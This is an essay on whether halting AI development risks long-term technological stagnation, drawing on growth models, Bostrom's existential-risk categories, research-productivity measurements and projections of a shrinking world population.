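# Technological stagnation as a catastrophic risk of halting AI

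## What stagnation means, and the argument that an AI halt would prolong it

Technological stagnation is a long period in which technology and output per person grow very slowly or not at all, without a prior collapse. Some economists and philosophers think the world is heading for one. They argue that new ideas are getting harder to find and that falling birth rates will eventually shrink the number of people looking for them. Several of these writers see advanced artificial intelligence as the main way to avoid stagnation, because the amount of research software can do does not depend on birth rates.

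People who want governments to halt AI development fear that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. But if continued progress depends on AI, a long halt carries a catastrophic risk of its own. How seriously to take that risk depends first on what stagnation means, because people use the word for conditions that differ enormously in severity.

### How new ideas drive growth

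An economy can raise output per person by giving each worker more equipment, or by finding better ways to use the workers and equipment it already has. Adding equipment brings diminishing returns. A baker with one oven gains a lot from a second but almost nothing from a tenth. A better way of baking, however, can be used by every bakery in the world at once. Growth that continues for generations therefore needs a steady supply of new ideas, and people or machines have to do the research that produces them.

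Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they infer their effect from what is left over. A common textbook formula is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets per unit of labour and capital combined. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. In terms of growth rates, the growth of A equals the growth of Y, minus a third of the growth of K, minus two thirds of the growth of L.

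Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year and the workforce by 1%. Then total factor productivity grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.33% a year. Output per worker grows by 2%, so better technology directly accounts for two thirds of the gain and extra capital per worker for the rest. That remaining third also depends on technology in the long run, because new methods are what make it worthwhile for firms to keep adding machines. If total factor productivity stopped growing, capital per worker would eventually level off, and so would output per worker.

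Since A is a residual, it also picks up better management, the movement of workers out of unproductive jobs, and errors in the data. A decade of slow growth in total factor productivity is therefore weak evidence that invention slowed, though a century of it would be much stronger evidence.

### Slow growth, plateau, decline and collapse

Stagnation covers both slow growth and a plateau. In slow growth, living standards still rise, but by less than people have come to expect. *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (Naudé, 2023) uses "Great Stagnation" in this sense when it describes the West as already in one. On a plateau, output per person stays level. Stagnation may end in economic decline or collapse, but it does not include them. In a decline, output per person falls while institutions and know-how survive. In a collapse, a civilization loses much of its economic and technological capability,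 usually fast and often along with many of its people.

Fading growth can put a ceiling on living standards, but growth that is slow and steady does not. If growth in output per person starts at 2% a year and halves every fifty years, it never reaches zero, but the yearly gains shrink so quickly that living standards never rise much above four times their starting level. If growth instead stayed at 0.1% a year, living standards would be lower than in the first case for about 1,450 years, but would then overtake them and keep rising.

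Growth has to stop eventually. *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (Sillitto, 2022), a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, repeats a calculation that 2% growth for 5,000 years would require each atom within reach to produce trillions of times the present world's output. Sillitto admits to not having checked the sums, and the date looks too early, because 5,000 years of such growth multiplies output by about 10⁴³, and the Earth alone has some 10⁵⁰ atoms. But the point holds after 10,000 years, when the multiple is about 10⁸⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. An end to growth is therefore not a catastrophe in itself, and what matters is how far a civilization has got when it happens.

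### Bostrom's four classes of existential risk

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) based a classification of existential risks on that question. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to cause the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. He measures that potential against technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the feasible maximum in economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilization need not have built everything it could, as long as it could do so easily and quickly if it chose.

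Bostrom then distinguishes four ways for the future to go permanently wrong:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

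Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into three kinds. In unrecovered collapse, civilization loses much of its present capability and never gets it back. In plateauing, progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilization goes through a very long cycle of ruin and rebuilding. His term is broader than the ordinary meaning of "stagnation", since two of the three kinds involve a collapse. The worry about halting AI is mainly about plateauing.

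In 2013 Bostrom thought plateauing seemed the less imminent threat, because social and technological change was so rapid. His example of plateauing is a stable global regime that blocks further technology, and he adds in an endnote that ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) likewise doubt that civilization can stay much as it is now into the distant future. They expect it to die out or transform itself, and they too cite the fast pace of current change.

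Both papers thus rely on a trend that the economists of stagnation expect to fade. Bostrom describes a plateau that rulers impose, while the economists describe one that nobody chooses. The argument against a halt combines these ideas. A government that wanted to stop all technology would have to police every laboratory and workshop, but if progress from human research is fading anyway, blocking AI alone might be enough to stop progress.

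### Three test cases

A global catastrophe, in the usual sense, seriously harms people across most of the world, whether or not humanity later recovers. An existential catastrophe is extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One can happen without the other, as three imagined futures illustrate.

A plateau that lasts 200 years and then gives way to renewed growth is not an existential catastrophe. Humanity still reaches maturity, and Bostrom, who is writing about how well humanity will eventually use the resources of the universe, calls a delay of even several million years "brief". Whether the plateau is a global catastrophe depends on the baseline. Nobody has lost anything compared with today. But if the economy would otherwise have grown at 2% a year, people at the end of the plateau would have been about fifty times richer without it, and several generations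 have died of diseases that better medicine might have cured. By that standard, the plateau is a very large global catastrophe, though the gap in wealth is only about sevenfold if growth would have been 1% a year.

Growth of 0.1% a year forever would not be permanent stagnation. Living standards would double about every 700 years and rise a thousandfold in about 7,000 years, compared with about 350 years at 2% growth. Growth cannot literally continue forever, for the reason already given, so this world must at some point approach the limits of what technology can do. By Bostrom's definition, it would suffer a long delay but no existential catastrophe, provided that nothing destroys it first. For people living in the next few centuries, it would look almost the same as the plateau, and like the plateau, it would be a global catastrophe if forgone gains count as harm.

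In the last case, humanity lives comfortably for 100,000 years at something like the present level of technology, and then an asteroid kills everyone. The impact is a global catastrophe, but the 100,000 years before it are not, at least if comfort is the measure. With ten billion people alive at a time and living to about eighty, some twelve trillion people would have had decent lives, roughly a hundred times as many as have ever been born. This future is still an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because humanity went extinct without reaching maturity. It would probably count as permanent stagnation too. According to an endnote on recurrent collapse, the cycles go on for a very long time and end in extinction. A long plateau that ends the same way seems no different.

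The verdict depends entirely on comparing what happened with what could have happened. A comfortable plateau of ten billion people lasting 100,000 years would contain 10¹⁵ years of human life. That is a thousandth of Bostrom's most cautious estimate of what the future could hold, 10¹⁸ years, which assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. It is a negligible fraction of the paper's lower bound for biological humans who settle other star systems, which is 10³⁴ years.

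A comfortable plateau does not quite fit Bostrom's own scheme. He classes permanent stagnation, like extinction, as "crushing" in severity, which he defines as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. If civilization stagnates at a comfortable level, nobody's quality of life falls, so the label fits only if the reduction is measured against the lives a mature civilization would have made possible. People would lose something they never had, and many moral views give that less weight than the loss of life in an extinction. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most ethical views would give priority to preventing extinction, and that the rest of Bostrom's definition does not concern a threat to existence at all. Bostrom also grants that the concept of an existential catastrophe does not itself imply that one would be bad.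 Calling stagnation "existential" therefore does not settle how bad it would be.

### Pauses and indefinite halts

A halt is an enforced stop, of any length, to the development of more capable AI. Existing systems stay in use, and other research can continue. A pause is a halt that those imposing it intend to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met, such as developers showing that they know how to control the next generation of systems. An indefinite halt has no set end, though it need not last forever.

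*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) gives a more exact version. It defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with what would have happened without them, and that have no fixed or predictable expiry date. "Advanced AI" means systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. Barnett's personal estimate of the chance of such restrictions was very wide, between 10% and 50%.

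The length of a halt matters because stagnation is slow. If AI would have raised growth, a ten-year pause delays those gains by about ten years, and people who would have lived to enjoy them may die in the meantime. That harm is real and possibly huge. But ten years is too short for human research to run down, so the pause would not by itself cause stagnation. A halt that lasted for generations could, even if nobody planned for it to last that long.

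### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Without advanced AI, growth in technology and output per person will fade, because ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers cannot keep rising.
2. Advanced AI is the main remedy.
3. A halt to AI development could last long enough for the fading of growth to matter.
4. Long stagnation is catastrophic, either in itself or because it leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers.
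5. Stagnation is hard to reverse once it has set in.
6. So a halt carries a catastrophic risk of its own, and anyone deciding whether to impose one must count that risk.

The pieces come from different writers, who do not all want the same thing.

MacAskill supplies most of the first two steps. In Sillitto's account of the book, if the whole world had 1.5 births per woman, the population would fall to about 100 million in 500 years, and since each advance makes the next one harder, innovation would drop to almost nothing unless the world handed it over to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In an August 2022 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that the limited supply of human research labour sets the present pace of technological progress. If AI took over the research, he said, people alive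 now might see the equivalent of thousands of years of progress.

MacAskill seems to think that stagnation and AI are both real dangers, which is compatible with favouring a halt of some length. The argument therefore shouldn't be read as a plea for building AI quickly. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review in The New Republic, describes MacAskill as calling for faster growth "even at great cost" in order to bring about advanced AI. MacAskill sounds much more worried in the interview, warning that AI systems with alien goals could leave humanity disempowered and the future without value. Sillitto also reports a fear that AI could lock in bad values for good.

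A 2025 essay argues that longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, should worry that humanity may never develop advanced AI. Without it, the essay argues, technology would stagnate permanently, and humans probably couldn't settle other star systems, manage dangerous biotechnology or defend the planet against asteroids. Extinction would realise none of humanity's potential and a stagnant future of 100,000 years perhaps a billionth of it, so the essay treats the two as about equally bad compared with a future that realises half. A moratorium on AI therefore carries a risk of its own, because it makes the stagnant future more likely. The essay also acknowledges the danger from misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human interests, and recommends building safeguards and beneficial AI together.

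The essay explains clearly enough why the stakes might be high, but its argument for the first premise is thin. It has no model of growth and offers little reason to think that human research would stop rather than slow down. At one point it says that AI could speed up scientific projects that might otherwise take millennia, but people would eventually finish such projects without AI. That describes the world of 0.1% growth, where a halt would cause an enormous delay but humanity would lose its potential only if some disaster struck first. The billionth is also an illustration, not an estimate, though the conclusion would hold for a much larger fraction.

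In a 2023 essay on the later steps, Barnett argues that only a very strong global authority, probably a world government, could keep AI out of existence for long. If that authority were stable, people might come over the centuries to see technological standstill as natural and desirable, while dangers unrelated to AI kept accumulating. Barnett does not find this outcome particularly plausible but says it would certainly qualify as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013, writing that global coordination strong enough to watch everyone, or to suppress dangerous information indefinitely, would itself create a serious risk of permanent stagnation.

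More recently, Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, has argued for speed largely on the grounds that it would benefit billions of people alive today, such as through faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. This argument is different from the six steps above, though people often make both. It would hold even if human research could keep growth at 2% for centuries, because it requires only that AI would do better, soon, and without disaster. It also applies to a short pause, while the argument from stagnation hardly does.

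Lifland (2022) shares MacAskill's concern for the far future, but argues in *My take on What We Owe the Future* that the book overestimates the risk from stagnation and underestimates the risk that misaligned AI will take over. Anyone who expects advanced AI within a few decades has little reason to fear a slowdown that would take a century or more to do serious harm, because AI would end the slowdown first. It also seems to me that stagnation is the wrong danger to focus on if AI is not halted.

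A long halt would remove further AI progress as a remedy and let the slowdown continue. The argument from stagnation is therefore much stronger as an objection to a long halt than as a general forecast.

The conclusion is only that a halt carries a risk, which leaves open whether AI carries a bigger one. The premises do not have to be certain for this risk to matter. If each of the five had an even chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold with a probability of about 3%, which is too large to ignore when the outcome is a permanent loss. But they are not independent. A government able to keep a halt in force for two centuries could probably also stop people from reversing it, so if a halt lasts, the stagnation is more likely to be hard to escape. However, if human research can sustain even very slow growth, most of the argument fails at the first step.

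## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

A long halt to AI would leave the search for new technology mostly to human researchers, so the first premise depends on how much growth they can keep producing. There are far more researchers than there used to be. Yet the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) points out in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that American growth has held steady at about 2% a year for 150 years. Either each researcher now adds less to growth than before, or something is keeping their discoveries from raising output.

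### The idea production function

Economists describe the search for new technology with an idea production function. A common version is

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

where A is total factor productivity, standing in for the stock of useful knowledge, N is the number of researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If two laboratories chase the same discovery, doubling the number of researchers brings less than twice the progress, and λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

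β is a net effect. Old discoveries help people make new ones, as the microscope helped biologists, and this pushes β down. But people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Newcomers also have more to learn before they can contribute anything, a barrier that *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists among the main explanations for falling research productivity. If the two effects cancel out, β is zero and a fixed number of researchers can keep growth constant forever. The economist Paul Romer assumed as much in an influential model of 1990.

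If β = 3 and λ = 1, doubling A cuts the last term to an eighth, since 2³ is 8. The economy then needs eight times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth drops to an eighth, say from 1% a year to 0.125%. With duplication, at λ = 0.75, the economy would need sixteen times as many researchers to maintain growth.

So if β is above zero, steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing. Productivity growth then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of N. For example, if β = 3, λ = 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, productivity eventually grows by a third of a percent a year. Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous growth models.

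### The measurements by Bloom and colleagues

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to find out whether β is above zero. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy's productivity, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, so a general rise in scientists' pay doesn't count as extra research effort, but hiring better and more expensive researchers does. Under Romer's assumption, research productivity should stay constant.

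For the American economy as a whole, they found that research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year, which halves it every 14 years. Most of this decline comes from the rise in research effort rather than the fall in growth.

These totals could arise even if researchers were as productive as ever. A growing economy makes more kinds of product, and researchers may have spread out over them. Each product would then get as much attention as before and improve as fast as before, so the overall growth rate would stay the same. To test this, Bloom and colleagues looked at individual technologies and firms.

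Computer chips are the most famous case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend called Moore's law. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in crops by yield per acre. Their narrow count of research effort covers only the breeding of better seeds, and their broader count adds protection against pests and weeds. On the narrow count, research on corn and soybeans rose more than twentyfold in forty years, while yields kept growing at roughly the same rate.

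In medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts new drugs approved in the United States and the years of life saved from particular diseases for each scientific paper or clinical trial. For firms, it compares research spending with growth in sales, employment, market value and sales per worker.

| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 5% |
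| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 7% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6–10% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4–7% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3–6% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | between a 3% fall and a 1% rise |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% |
| Years of life saved, cancer | 1975–2006 | 1–6% |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 4–7% |
| Growth of individual firms | since about 1980 | 8–10% |

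Cotton is the only exception, and only on the broader count of research. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy's review of this study and complementary evidence, also describes a steady rise in the research needed for each improvement across varied fields.

The yearly decline in research productivity is a poor guide to which field is closest to exhaustion, because fields progress at different speeds. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year, faster than in the whole economy, but this was slow relative to the progress made, since transistor density grew by about 35% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of only 0.2, so each doubling of density raised the research needed to keep growing at the same rate by about 15%. For the whole economy, the paper estimates a β of about 3, which means the research needed rises eightfold with each doubling of productivity.

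The calculations take λ to be 1. If λ is really 0.75, the 23-fold rise in effort was worth only about a tenfold rise, and research productivity fell about 19-fold instead of 41-fold. Crowding among researchers would explain the rest of the measured fall. This adjustment makes little difference to long-run growth, which depends on the ratio of β to λ. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), by John Fernald and Charles Jones, calculates that ideas grow by 1.61% a year while research effort grows by 4.2%, which implies a ratio of about 2.6.

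### Sources of growth that run out

If research has become so much less productive, why has American growth held up at all? Partly because the country kept adding researchers, but that is only one of several changes that cannot go on indefinitely. Jones has split the 2% annual growth in output per person since the 1950s into its sources:

- Rising education contributed about 0.5 percentage points.
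- A rising share of the population in work contributed about 0.2 points.
- A better match of people and capital to jobs contributed about 0.3 points, for instance as barriers that had kept women and Black Americans out of skilled professions weakened.
- A rising share of workers doing research contributed about 0.7 points.
- Growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers, contributed the remaining 0.3 points.

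The first four add up to 1.7 points. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones attributes only around 20% of the total to population growth and more than 80% to the temporary sources. People cannot spend their whole lives in school, and the share of people who work or do research cannot exceed 100%.

The split between research and population depends on the semi-endogenous model, so it isn't independent evidence for the model. The contribution of education depends much less on the model. Years of schooling rose enormously over the twentieth century, and it is hard to imagine them rising that much again.

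The temporary sources of growth could plausibly sustain it for another generation or two. In rich countries, roughly one worker in a hundred is a researcher. With β = 3 and λ = 1, output per worker keeps growing at 2% a year, and total factor productivity at 1.33%, only if research effort grows by 4% a year. If the workforce stayed constant, one worker in ten would have to be a researcher after about 60 years, and every worker after about 120. Growth would fade well before then, because some workers are needed to produce food and other essentials. But ideas cross borders, so growth depends on the number of researchers worldwide, and countries that employ few today could add many more.

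### Hidden benefits, long lags and new fields

Not everyone accepts that research productivity has fallen. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* also reports that the literature has at least five ways of measuring it, which do not rise and fall together.

Errors in measuring growth cannot explain the whole fall in research productivity. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses much of the benefit of software and the internet, such as free search engines and online encyclopedias. Growth since the 1990s could well have been faster than it looks, although the statistics also missed much of the value of older inventions such as antibiotics and electric light. Even if growth had not slowed at all since the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, because research effort rose 23-fold. For productivity to have stayed constant, growth today would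 have to be 23 times as fast as in the 1930s, and no statistical office could overlook that. Hidden benefits also don't affect the figures for crop yields or transistors, which are physical quantities.

Discoveries may also take decades to raise output, so that today's growth reflects the smaller research effort of the past. A constant lag changes little, because it shifts the whole comparison back by the same number of years, but a lengthening lag would explain part of the decline. Research effort rose by a bit more than 4% a year, so if the typical lag grew by twenty years over the period, the 41-fold fall would shrink to about 18-fold, leaving much of the decline unexplained.

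A more interesting objection is that technologies yield smaller improvements as they mature, and then new ones replace them. Diminishing returns to research on candles, for example, would not show that lighting could no longer improve. Corn and heart disease are old subjects, and research on them can become less productive while newer fields make rapid progress. However, the figures for the whole economy include the contributions of new fields. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, these included antibiotics, jet aircraft, nuclear power and computing, and growth per researcher still fell steeply. The next new field could still be far more productive than any of those, but the evidence gives no particular reason to expect this and cannot rule it out.

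*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short essay, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find in this sense, but adds that people also get better at finding them and that growth has sped up over the long run of history. On that view, the slowdown of the past fifty years is an aberration. The historical point is correct, and it fits the formula, in which growth accelerates whenever N^λ rises faster than A^β. For most of history, a growing population and a growing share of people with the leisure and education to invent things could produce that acceleration. It is therefore a poor guide to what happens if the number of researchers levels off.

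Scientific papers have become less disruptive by one index, which some writers see as a further sign of decline. The index is based on whether later papers cite a work alone or together with the older work it builds on. *Below the Surface* (2026) lists several studies that challenge the index and a review that defends the finding of a decline, and the economic case is stronger without this evidence. The paper also cites a more useful finding that small teams tend to disrupt a field and large teams tend to develop existing ideas, while teams in general keep growing. If the way scientists organise and fund their work explains part of the fall in research productivity, better institutions could reverse some of that fall without AI.

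### Whether the problem lies in ideas or in firms

The most serious recent challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from the growth of output, so anything else that lowers growth, such as weaker competition or worse regulation, looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead treat patents as a direct measure of ideas. They matched patents to census records for all private American firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021, and separately examined how research leads to patents and how patents are associated with growth.

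The first link, from research spending to patents, showed no general decline. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose, as did measures that give more weight to influential patents. Additional spending also appeared to become more effective. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending typically produced about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, the increase was about 40%. A test of whether the average firm was patenting less than its research spending would predict showed a clear long-run decline in only 2 of 18 versions.

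The second link, between patents and sales per worker, strengthened over time. In the first five years of the data, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster saw sales per worker grow 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, the gap was 3.7 points. If firms had been filing ever more trivial patents, this relationship should have weakened.

The result depends heavily on which firms are counted. Among listed companies, which Bloom and colleagues used, simple patent counts per research dollar fell. But manufacturers' share of patents has dropped from more than half to less than a third since the 1970s, while the share held by firms in information and professional services has grown. A sample dominated by older industrial companies would miss some of this shift.

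The findings are impressive, but they concern output per researcher, while living standards depend on proportional improvement, which is what Bloom and colleagues measure. If a thousand researchers produce a thousand equally useful ideas every year, they never become less productive in Fort's sense. But after ten years, a year's work adds about 10% to the stock of ideas, and after a hundred years about 1%. The growth rate falls sharply even though ideas are as easy to find as ever, which is the case of β = 1 in the formula. Constant or even slowly rising output per researcher is therefore not enough to sustain the same rate of proportional improvement.

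Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents need not mean a faster-growing stock of patents, but they report that the growth rate of the national stock has risen over time, with large swings. This counts against a high β, if patents are a fair measure of ideas. But research spending has tripled since 1977, so the growth rate would also have had to triple for research productivity in Bloom's sense to stay constant.

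Patents are also only a subset of ideas, as the paper says, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones nobody patents. New drugs are a useful check because approved drugs are more uniform than patents. Even by a simple count, the number of new drugs per unit of research fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015.

Growth has not risen, even though patents still go along with it. In the data, factors common to all firms have held growth down, especially after 2002. Firms may benefit less than they used to from each other's ideas, perhaps because very large companies keep their methods to themselves or stop rivals from growing. But Fort and colleagues did not measure the spread of ideas directly. The common factors are whatever remains after accounting for each firm's own patents, size, age and employment, and for 2007–2012 they presumably include the financial crisis.

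Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, argue that rivals have been making firms' research obsolete faster. They found that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing roughly doubled from 1976 to 2018. They also ask why managers have neither complained nor cut back if research productivity at private firms is really falling by 8–10% a year. In their model, a firm invests until the return on research just covers its cost, which includes the interest rate, the after-tax price of research and the speed at which results become obsolete. Interest rates and after-tax prices fell while returns rose, so in the model obsolescence must have sped up. For example, VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, dominated its market for only a few years before Lotus replaced it.

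This explains how research can be lucrative for firms and disappointing for everyone else. A company that improves a product by 2% and takes the whole market from a competitor earns far more than the 2% that society gains. The same explanation answers the question about managers, because they care about profit and a small improvement is worth more in a larger market. The national figures fit this explanation. Manufacturing output per hour has grown by just 0.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and in the previous business cycle it grew by 0.1%.

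The decline could be partly temporary for another reason. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in which research productivity falls because a growing share of workers choose research over production. If the most gifted researchers joined first, later recruits lower the average. That effect ends once the share of workers in research stops rising.

These studies weaken the claim that discoveries are running out, and they make a β as high as 3 less certain. If the obstacle is that ideas are harder to spread or sell, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests, governments might raise growth through competition policy or better regulation, even during a halt. Adding researchers, human or artificial, would also do less for growth than Bloom's figures suggest, as the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes. But none of this shows that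 a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth.

### Growth if research effort stops rising

Current figures show no sign that stagnation is close. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, revised up from a first estimate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures are volatile (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*).

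These figures include the effect of extra equipment, so they overstate technological growth. A recovery in growth also does not mean that research productivity has recovered, because a rising research effort can keep growth steady while each researcher contributes less. If AI already accounts for part of the recovery, the figures are an even weaker guide to what human research could sustain on its own.

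Suppose research effort stops rising and stays at today's level, with output per worker initially growing by 2% a year. If β is 3, growth falls to about 0.7% after 50 years, 0.4% after a century and 0.1% after some 475 years. Living standards after a century are a bit more than twice today's, compared with about seven times at a steady 2%. If β is 1, which fits the patent evidence better, growth after a century is still about 0.9% and living standards are about three and a half times today's.

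Living standards have no ceiling in either case. As growth slows, knowledge accumulates more slowly, so the next slowdown takes longer to arrive. After a thousand years with β = 3, people would be about six times as rich as now and still getting richer, though by too little each year for anyone to notice. This is severe stagnation in the ordinary sense, but in this model living standards would plateau only if the number of researchers kept shrinking, as it might if the world's population did.

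## Whether a shrinking population would end growth

The most plausible reason for the number of researchers to keep falling is a shrinking world population. But this decline would end growth only if it lasted a very long time and nothing else replaced the missing people.

### How soon the population may start to shrink

Without migration, a population stays constant if women have slightly more than two children on average. This replacement fertility is about 2.1 in rich countries and a little higher worldwide, because in poorer countries more girls die before they can become mothers.

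The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. The UN still listed this edition as its flagship in September 2026. Its main projection has the population reaching about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to *Global population to peak this century*, a summary by the sustainability institute IISD. The average number of births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in the 2024 estimates. Fertility is already below 2.1 in 131 of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks, and these 131 have about 68% of the world's people, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026).

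The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. A Chinese news report on the same research, 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026), puts the peak at nine billion people and world fertility in 2026 at about 2.2 or lower, roughly the replacement rate. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also found that the underlying trend in fertility is still downward in 219 countries and territories and has clearly levelled off in none.

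Fertility is now falling in poorer countries too. Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Europe now has higher fertility than Thailand, and Tokyo has higher fertility than Mexico City or Bogotá. This removes one reason to expect the world's population not to shrink, which was that poorer countries would keep having larger families for a long time.

Populations keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children and growing old. The UN projects that the world's population will hardly shrink before 2100. But the decline could be much steeper in the countries that do most of the research. China's working-age population, for example, may fall from a peak of one billion to around 300 million by 2100, according to a summary by MIT.

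### Why the decline might not stop by itself

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that there is no good reason to expect the world population to peak and then settle at eight or ten billion, as many people assume. The spike in the title is the shape of a graph of world population over thousands of years, with a steep rise and then, if births stay below two per woman, a nearly as steep fall. The population will level off only if births return to replacement, and a smaller population gives couples no obvious reason to want more children. They point out that countries where women's lifetime births have fallen well below two have not since returned to replacement.

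That record covers only a few generations, so it is weak evidence about the 23rd century. Customs could change, or groups that have many children could come to make up most of the population. But the argument requires only that a recovery isn't automatic, and Spears and Geruso seem right about that.

Small differences in family size have large effects on population over centuries. If replacement fertility is 2.1 births per woman and a generation lasts thirty years, a rate of 1.8 eventually shrinks the population by about 0.5% a year, and a rate of 1.55 by about 1%. At 1% a year, a population halves every 69 years. Ten billion people would become one billion in 230 years and 100 million in 460.

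### The Empty Planet result

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what such a decline does in the standard models of growth, which had nearly always assumed a constant or growing population. He simplifies by letting everyone produce goods and ideas at the same time, so N in the idea production function is the whole population. There is no capital, and in his worked example income per person is simply A. The population falls at a constant rate η:

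N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

where N₀ is the population today and t is the number of years from now.

Take first the model that is kindest to growth, Romer's, in which ideas do not get harder to find. Economists call it fully endogenous. Here β is 0 and λ is 1, so the growth rate is proportional to the population. If income per person grows at rate g today, then after t years it grows at

g × e^(−ηt)

Adding up these growth rates over all future time gives g/η. That sum is the total rise in the logarithm of income, so income per person approaches a ceiling of

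today's income × e^(g/η)

In Jones's example, g and η are both 1%, so the exponent is 1 and the ceiling is e (about 2.7) times today's income. Total future growth would equal a hundred years of growth at the present rate.

A population that shrinks by 1% a year forever will live, in total, only a hundred times as many years as it lives this year. For eight billion people, that is 800 billion years, or ten billion lifetimes of eighty years. Those people can make only a limited number of discoveries.

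If ideas do get harder to find, β is above zero and the model is semi-endogenous. Putting the shrinking population into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = α × N₀^λ × e^(−ληt) × A^(−β)

To solve this, multiply both sides by A^β. The left side is then the rate at which A^β/β rises over time, and the right side no longer contains A, so it can be added up over time as before. After dividing by the starting value, the result is

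(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (β × g)/(λ × η) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

As t grows, the last bracket approaches 1, and productivity approaches

A₀ × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

With β = 3 and λ = 1, the ceiling is the cube root of 4, about 1.6 times today's level. With β = 2 and λ = 0.75, which fits the data on research productivity about as well, the ceiling is 1.9 times today's level. Living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes, which Jones calls the Empty Planet result.

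Both sides of the dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find imply a ceiling on income if the population shrinks. They differ only on its height, which ranges from about 1.6 to 2.7 times today's income. Income could keep growing without a ceiling only if ideas became much easier to find. In Jones's example, β would have to be −1 or lower, so that each doubling of knowledge made up for a halving of the population. Measurements of research productivity suggest that ideas are getting harder to find.

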